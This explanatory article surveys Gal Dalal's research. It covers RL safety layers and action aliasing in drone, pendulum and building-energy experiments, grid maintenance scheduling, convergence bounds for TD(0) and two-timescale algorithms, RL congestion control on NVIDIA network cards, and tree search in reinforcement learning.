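Markgraf and colleagues tested this with TD3 on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each version. The first two tasks were to balance a pendulum and to balance a drone. In the third, a robot had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. The fourth was to run a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms comfortable. The table shows average total rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better.

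| Task | Layer as part of the environment | Layer as part of the policy | Layer as part of the policy, with the better repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Training through the layer without a repair did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged to a good policy. Pham and colleagues had seen a similar failure with their simulated robot arm in 2017.

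The repairs penalise the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. In the example above, the squared distance is 0.2 for $(1, 0)$ and 0.45 for $(1.2, 0.1)$, so the learner can now tell them apart. The simpler repair adds this penalty at each step, which can move a proposed action to the boundary of the safe region but no further. The other trains a second network to predict all future penalties, and can move the policy well inside the safe region. This second repair did better on three tasks, but the simpler one did better on navigation, where the shortest safe path runs beside an obstacle. The table shows each repair at the best of four penalty weights, so it somewhat overstates how well they perform.

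Penalties were less reliable when the layer was part of the environment. At the best weight, they improved the drone's average reward from −49.4 to −42.8, but every weight worsened results for the pendulum and the building. Other methods can avoid aliasing by mapping unsafe actions into the interior of the safe set, or by choosing actions only from that set. Markgraf and colleagues note that these methods usually require the safe set to have a convenient shape.

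Training through the layer also took about 3 to 12 times as long. The slowdown comes from differentiating a general-purpose solver, so it shouldn't apply to Dalal's layer, whose derivative is the short formula above.

The experiments by Markgraf and colleagues apply to Dalal's method only indirectly, because they calculated safe sets from known models and did not use a learned layer. However, they list the 2018 paper among those that put the correction inside the policy, and DDPG, which Dalal and colleagues used, is the kind of algorithm that aliasing affects. Dalal and colleagues nevertheless found that the layer sped up learning. One likely reason is that their targets lay well inside the limits, so a good policy rarely needed correcting.

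Yun and colleagues also train their policy through a projection. They prove that the projection doesn't restrict which safe policies the network can represent, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one.

### Whether the policy is safe without the layer

In the 2018 videos, the layer corrected the spaceship less and less as training went on. If a policy learns to stay within the limits on its own, engineers might be able to remove the layer after training, or at least worry less about it failing.

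*CALOS*, a 2026 drone study, tried removing its safety layer, which takes its limits from the drone's known equations of motion. The study doesn't cite Dalal's 2018 paper, but it does cite work by Chow and colleagues, who had extended Dalal's layer. The drones learned to follow a figure-of-eight path without tilting more than 60 degrees.

With the layer switched off after training, the two versions of CALOS strayed from the path by an average of 6.2 and 6.7 centimetres, almost the same as with it on. A policy trained with PPO alone strayed by 15.7 centimetres. On a circular path not used in training, CALOS without its layer strayed by about 4 centimetres and PPO by 16.5. *CALOS* attributes these results to the layer keeping the drone out of hopeless positions during training, so that all of its experience was useful.

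These figures show that the policies flew better, but not that they were safe. *CALOS* gives no count of tilt violations with the layer off. When the drone started far from the path, it could break the limit even with the layer on. In that test, the version with the exact solver exceeded 60 degrees in 3,069 episodes, compared with 4,096 for PPO alone, and reached a tilt of almost 100 degrees.

Markgraf and colleagues counted how often the layer still had to correct a fully trained TD3 policy. When the layer was part of the environment and there was no penalty, it corrected the policy about 194 times per episode on the drone task and 84 times on the navigation task. Without the layer, those policies would have taken actions that it had classified as unsafe. Action aliasing would predict this, since proposing an unsafe action doesn't reduce a policy's reward if the layer always corrects it.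 On the pendulum task, where staying safe and balancing well require much the same actions, the layer made almost no corrections.

Penalising corrections can reduce this dependence, though it sometimes lowers the reward. With the largest penalty, corrections on the drone task fell to 46 per episode and the reward improved. On the building task, a smaller penalty eliminated corrections, but the average reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task, no penalty brought the number of corrections below 80.

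## Dalal's work on power grids, learning theory and datacenter networks

Dalal began his research on electricity grids before the safety layer, and both share the same main idea: replacing a slow or unknown part of a system with a fast approximation learned from data. He used this idea again in his work on network cards at NVIDIA. Between the grid and network card research, he studied how quickly common RL algorithms learn.

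### Planning maintenance on a power grid

Grid operators have to switch off transmission lines to repair them, and they choose the dates months or years ahead. The best month to switch off a particular line depends on how the grid would run without it on each day of that month. Every day, the operator decides which generators to run tomorrow, a problem called *unit commitment*. The answer depends on forecasts of demand and wind, how much power each line can carry, and how quickly generators can start and stop. To judge a maintenance schedule, a planner has to solve this daily problem for many possible patterns of wind and demand in every month, and repeat this for every alternative schedule.

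On a standard test grid, an exact solver took 81 seconds to solve the problem for a single day. Simulating one year for each of 75 candidate schedules would mean solving 27,375 daily problems, which would take about 26 days if a machine solved them one after another. A search for the best schedule would repeat these simulations many times.

In *Unit Commitment using Nearest Neighbor as a Short-Term Proxy*, Dalal, Gilboa and colleagues (2016) solved 14,000 daily problems in advance and stored the solutions. For each new day, their program finds the stored day with the most similar demand, wind and set of working lines, and reuses its solution. This lookup took 0.31 seconds, which would cut the 26 days to about 2.4 hours. On 1,000 test days, the predicted cost was off by 3.6% on average. Building the store took about two days on a computing cluster. A store of only 1,000 days still kept the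 error to 8%.

The method's weakness is that the store has to cover the possible combinations of missing lines. With 18 lines due for maintenance, there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations. For their larger test grid, Dalal and his co-authors therefore gave each of three zones its own four months of the year for repairs, which left about $3 \times 2^8 = 768$ combinations. This made the problem manageable but ruled out any better schedule that mixed the zones.

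Dalal, Gilboa and colleagues (2018), in *Chance-Constrained Outage Scheduling using a Machine Learning Proxy*, used the lookup to search for a schedule with a low expected operating cost. The schedule also had to satisfy two *chance constraints*, limits that must hold with at least a stated probability:

$$P(r \ge 0.8) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad P(LS \le 0.5\%) \ge 0.95.$$

Here $r$ is the share of single-component failures that the grid could withstand, and $LS$ is the demand that the operator has to disconnect, as a percentage of total load capacity. Both are averages over the one-year planning period.

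These constraints are much looser than the safety layer's limits, which apply at every step. A grid that could withstand 85% of failures in eleven months and only 30% in the twelfth would still average just above 80%. But wind, demand and equipment failures are random, so there may be no schedule that meets a strict limit in every possible hour.

Dalal and his co-authors used the *cross-entropy method* to find a schedule. Each round draws 75 schedules at random, simulates them in parallel, keeps the best and makes similar schedules more likely in the next round. A schedule that violates a chance constraint receives a penalty. Learning from violations is acceptable because they happen only in simulation.

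The researchers tested the search on two standard grids, IEEE-RTS79 and IEEE-RTS96, which they altered to create bottlenecks. The task was to schedule 13 month-long line outages on the first and 30 on the second. On the smaller grid, reliability started at an acceptable 83%, and the search reduced the disconnected load to 0.4%. On the larger one, the search raised reliability to 83% with 0.05% of the load disconnected.

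The researchers also compared their schedule for the larger grid with 100 random ones. Theirs was cheaper, was more reliable and disconnected less load, except that one random schedule had a reliability above 90% but disconnected far more load. Random schedules are easy to beat, and the researchers did not compare theirs with one made by an experienced planner. They also evaluated the chosen schedule only ten times in the final comparison, which is too few to confirm that it would meet a target with 95% probability. A schedule that missed a target 10% of the time would pass all ten independent evaluations about 35% of the time.

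An earlier paper, *Hierarchical Decision Making In Electricity Grid Management* by Dalal, Gilboa and Mannor (2016), looked at a shorter horizon. Each day, a policy chose one of 20 sets of generators for the next day, and a simple rule then adjusted their output every hour. The researchers trained a model to predict the grid's hourly reliability and used it to compare daily policies. In simulation, the policy they found was more reliable than choosing the cheapest set, the most flexible set or a random one. They trained the model with TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning. Researchers had used TD(0) for decades, but no one had proved how fast its standard form learns when it estimates values from features of a state, as it did in this paper.

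### How fast temporal-difference learning converges

TD(0) estimates the *value* of a state, meaning the total discounted reward that a fixed policy can expect from there. In the linear version, a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, the *features*, describes each state, and the estimate is $\theta^\top \phi(s)$ for some weights $\theta$. Each time the system moves from a state $s_n$ to a state $s'_n$ and earns a reward $r_n$, the algorithm updates the weights:

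$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \alpha_n \left[ r_n + \gamma\, \theta_n^\top \phi(s'_n) - \theta_n^\top \phi(s_n) \right] \phi(s_n).$$

The bracket is the difference between a slightly better-informed estimate and the old one. Suppose the algorithm values the current state at 10 and the next at 12, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The better-informed estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$, so the bracket is 1.8 and the update raises the old estimate by an amount that depends on the step size $\alpha_n$.

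Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that the weights eventually settle at a fixed solution $\theta^*$, but not how many updates this takes. A *finite-sample bound* limits the error after a given number of updates. In *Finite Sample Analyses for TD(0) with Function Approximation*, Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues (2017) proved the first such bounds for the standard algorithm. Earlier results covered modified versions, which averaged the weights, forced them back into a fixed region or set the step sizes using quantities that are unknown in practice.

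Their main theorem uses step sizes $\alpha_n = (n+1)^{-\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \theta_n - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{K_2}{n^{\sigma}} + K_1 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\, n^{1-\sigma}\right).$$

The exponential term describes how quickly the effect of the algorithm's starting point would fade without randomness, and the other term comes from noise in the samples. $\lambda$ depends on the features and on how the system moves between states, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants that depend on $\lambda$ and $\sigma$. The table shows how far each term has shrunk when $\lambda = 0.2$, leaving out the constants.

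| Updates | Starting error, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Starting error, $\sigma = 0.9$ | Noise, $\sigma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.00025 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.000004 |

With $\sigma = 0.9$, the steps shrink so fast that the noise almost disappears, but after a million updates the bound on the starting error has fallen by only a third. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the starting error soon vanishes and the noise dominates. Practitioners already knew about this trade-off, and the theorem quantifies it. However, the constants can be large, so the table shows only how fast the bound falls, not how big the error is.

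A second theorem covers step sizes of $1/(n+1)$ and holds with high probability instead of on average. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error falls as $n^{-\min\{1/2,\ \lambda/(\lambda+1)\}}$. Here $\lambda$ is now any positive number below the real parts of all the eigenvalues of the matrix $A = \mathbb{E}[\phi(\phi - \gamma\phi')^\top]$, where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of the current and next states. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponent is 1/11, and halving the error takes $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times as many updates.

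The assumptions Dalal and colleagues make rule out the faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$ that they give for $\lambda$ above 1. They require every feature vector to have a length of at most 1/2, so no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)/4$, which is less than 1/2. The exponent is therefore always below 1/3, and halving the error takes more than 8 times as many updates.

Both theorems assume that each sample is drawn independently from the states that the policy visits in the long run. A real program sees states in sequence, and a server that is hot now will probably still be hot a second later. Dalal and his co-authors acknowledge that the assumption fails in practice, but note that many RL programs store and shuffle their experience, which weakens the link between successive samples. Other researchers soon removed the assumption. According to *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear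 Function Approximation* (2024), one analysis handled consecutive samples, and a later one did so without forcing the weights back into a fixed region.

### Algorithms with two learning speeds

TD(0) can fail when it evaluates one policy using data from another. Gradient TD methods fix this by learning a second set of weights, $w$, alongside $\theta$. They update $w$ with larger steps so that it adjusts faster than $\theta$ changes. If the step sizes are $n^{-\alpha}$ for $\theta$ and $n^{-\beta}$ for $w$, then $\alpha$ must be larger than $\beta$.

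*Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) gave the first finite-sample bound for such two-speed algorithms. The best rate it allows approaches $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about 8 times as many updates. *A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound* (Dalal, Szörényi and Thoppe, 2019) improved the rates to $n^{-\alpha/2}$ for $\theta$ and $n^{-\beta/2}$ for $w$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, halving the error in $\theta$ takes about 4 times as many updates. The paper also proved that no better rates are possible in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

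Both papers analyse algorithms that pull the weights back into a fixed region, but very rarely. In the first million updates, the earlier version does this 20 times and the later one 7 times. The 2019 paper also points out that an algorithm with a single learning speed can achieve the same rate, so the bounds don't explain why anyone should use two. Dalal and his co-authors suggest that the constants may explain it.

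Later work applies to a wider range of algorithms. *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) covers consecutive samples in the linear case. *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions* (2025) also allows consecutive samples, and it replaces linearity with the weaker condition that each update, on average, brings the weights closer to a solution. Under this condition, the mean squared error falls as $n^{-2/3}$, so the error falls as about $n^{-1/3}$. This is slower than the 2019 rate for linear algorithms.

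In September 2026, Singh, Borkar and Moulines extended the theory in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* to algorithms whose slow weights affect which data they see next. These include *actor-critic* methods, which improve a policy while estimating its value, and which Dalal and his co-authors had named as a direction for future work. For one such method, Singh and colleagues proved that the gap between the policy's value and the best value any allowed policy can achieve shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

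These bounds limit how far an estimate is from its final value. None of them concerns safety during learning, and an algorithm can converge quickly while its policy does damage.

### Congestion control on network cards

In a datacenter, thousands of data streams, or *flows*, share the same links. When they send too much data at once, queues build up, messages arrive late and switches drop packets. A congestion control algorithm on each network card prevents this by adjusting how fast each flow sends. Engineers write the rules for most of these algorithms by hand, and rules that suit steady traffic often react too slowly to sudden bursts.

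Dalal co-authored *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2021), which describes a policy trained for this task in simulation. The policy controls one flow and receives only that flow's sending rate, the policy's own recent decisions and the *round-trip time*, the time a message takes to reach its destination and come back. Its reward is highest when the delay multiplied by the square root of the sending rate equals a set target. Flows that share a congested link have about the same delay, so they can all hit the target only by sending at the same rate. This encourages fair sharing even though the flows can't communicate.

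The policy was a neural network, and it was far too slow for a network card. Round trips in these networks take about 10 microseconds, so the card has to decide within about 2. Its processor also has only hundreds of bytes of memory available for the policy and can't do floating-point arithmetic. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, with Dalal as the last author, solved this in three steps:

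| Version of the policy | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| Smaller network with a memory component, using whole numbers | 450 microseconds |
| Simple network that reads a short window of recent history | 17 microseconds |
| Decision trees trained to imitate the simple network | 0.9 microseconds |

The researchers ran the trained network, recorded its inputs and decisions, and fitted up to 10 small trees to reproduce the decisions. Each tree reaches its output after at most four yes-or-no tests, which the card can run as if-else statements. In simulation, the trees performed almost exactly as well as the network when both had the same reaction time.

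The difference in speed had a large effect on real hardware. In a test with seven network cards and 64 flows, the trees used 86% of the link's capacity and lost fewer than two packets per flow, while the neural networks used about a third of the capacity and lost about 60,000 packets per flow. With only 16 flows, the neural networks did slightly better, using 91% of the capacity against the trees' 86%, probably because there was less congestion to react to.

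The main tests ran on a cluster of 64 computers with NVIDIA ConnectX-6Dx cards. The researchers compared the trees with DCQCN, a widely used algorithm, and Swift, which responds to delays. The table gives the largest average number of packets lost per flow in each type of test. The last row comes from the seven-computer cluster.

| Traffic | DCQCN | Swift | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many computers sending to one | 886.4 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
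| All computers sending to all others | 225.1 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Bursts of short flows interrupting long ones | 57.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DCQCN delivered slightly more data than the RL policy when many computers sent to one, but with much longer delays. The RL policy delivered more data with shorter delays than either competing method when all computers sent to all. It did worse on a test with very small (32-byte) messages, where it slowed down unnecessarily.

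These results are good evidence that a learned policy can work on real network cards, but the traffic came from benchmarks lasting up to a minute rather than from customers' programs. The researchers wrote their own version of Swift because there was no official one. They couldn't test a third competing algorithm, HPCC, because their switches didn't provide the measurements it needs.

The decision trees are also easier to examine than a neural network. Fuhrer and colleagues gave them artificial inputs and found that they cut a flow's rate by 11% when an underused link suddenly became congested, but by only 6% when the link was already congested. DCQCN, by contrast, cuts harder as congestion continues. The researchers think the policy learned to account for other flows slowing down too.

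This project avoided the problem of safe exploration because NVIDIA had a realistic simulator of its own cards. The policy learned only in the simulator and stayed fixed once it was on the cards.

### Looking several steps ahead

*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, by Efroni, Dalal, Scherrer and Mannor, won the 2019 AAAI award. NVIDIA Research describes it as ranking first among 1,150 accepted papers. Programs such as AlphaZero choose a move by searching a tree of possible futures. A common way to combine search with learning is to pick the action using the search but ignore the return found along the best path when updating the value estimates. The paper proves that this can prevent the estimates from converging. If the updates do use that return and there is no noise, each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma^h$, where $h$ is the search depth. With $\gamma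 = 0.99$ and a depth of 10, that is a reduction of about 10% per round.

Dalal returned to tree search in SoftTreeMax, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 and was still the newest paper on his NVIDIA page in June 2026. Many RL policies score each action and use a formula called softmax to choose high-scoring actions more often. *SoftTreeMax* (2022), the first version of the paper, describes a method that instead scores an action by the futures that could follow it, up to a depth $d$. At depth zero, the method is ordinary softmax. *Policy Gradient with Tree Expansion* (2023) proves that the variance of the gradient, the noisy signal used to update the policy, falls exponentially with depth. However, the method needs a model that can predict those futures, and the size of a full search also grows exponentially with depth. With four possible actions, a search eight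 steps deep has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ end points.
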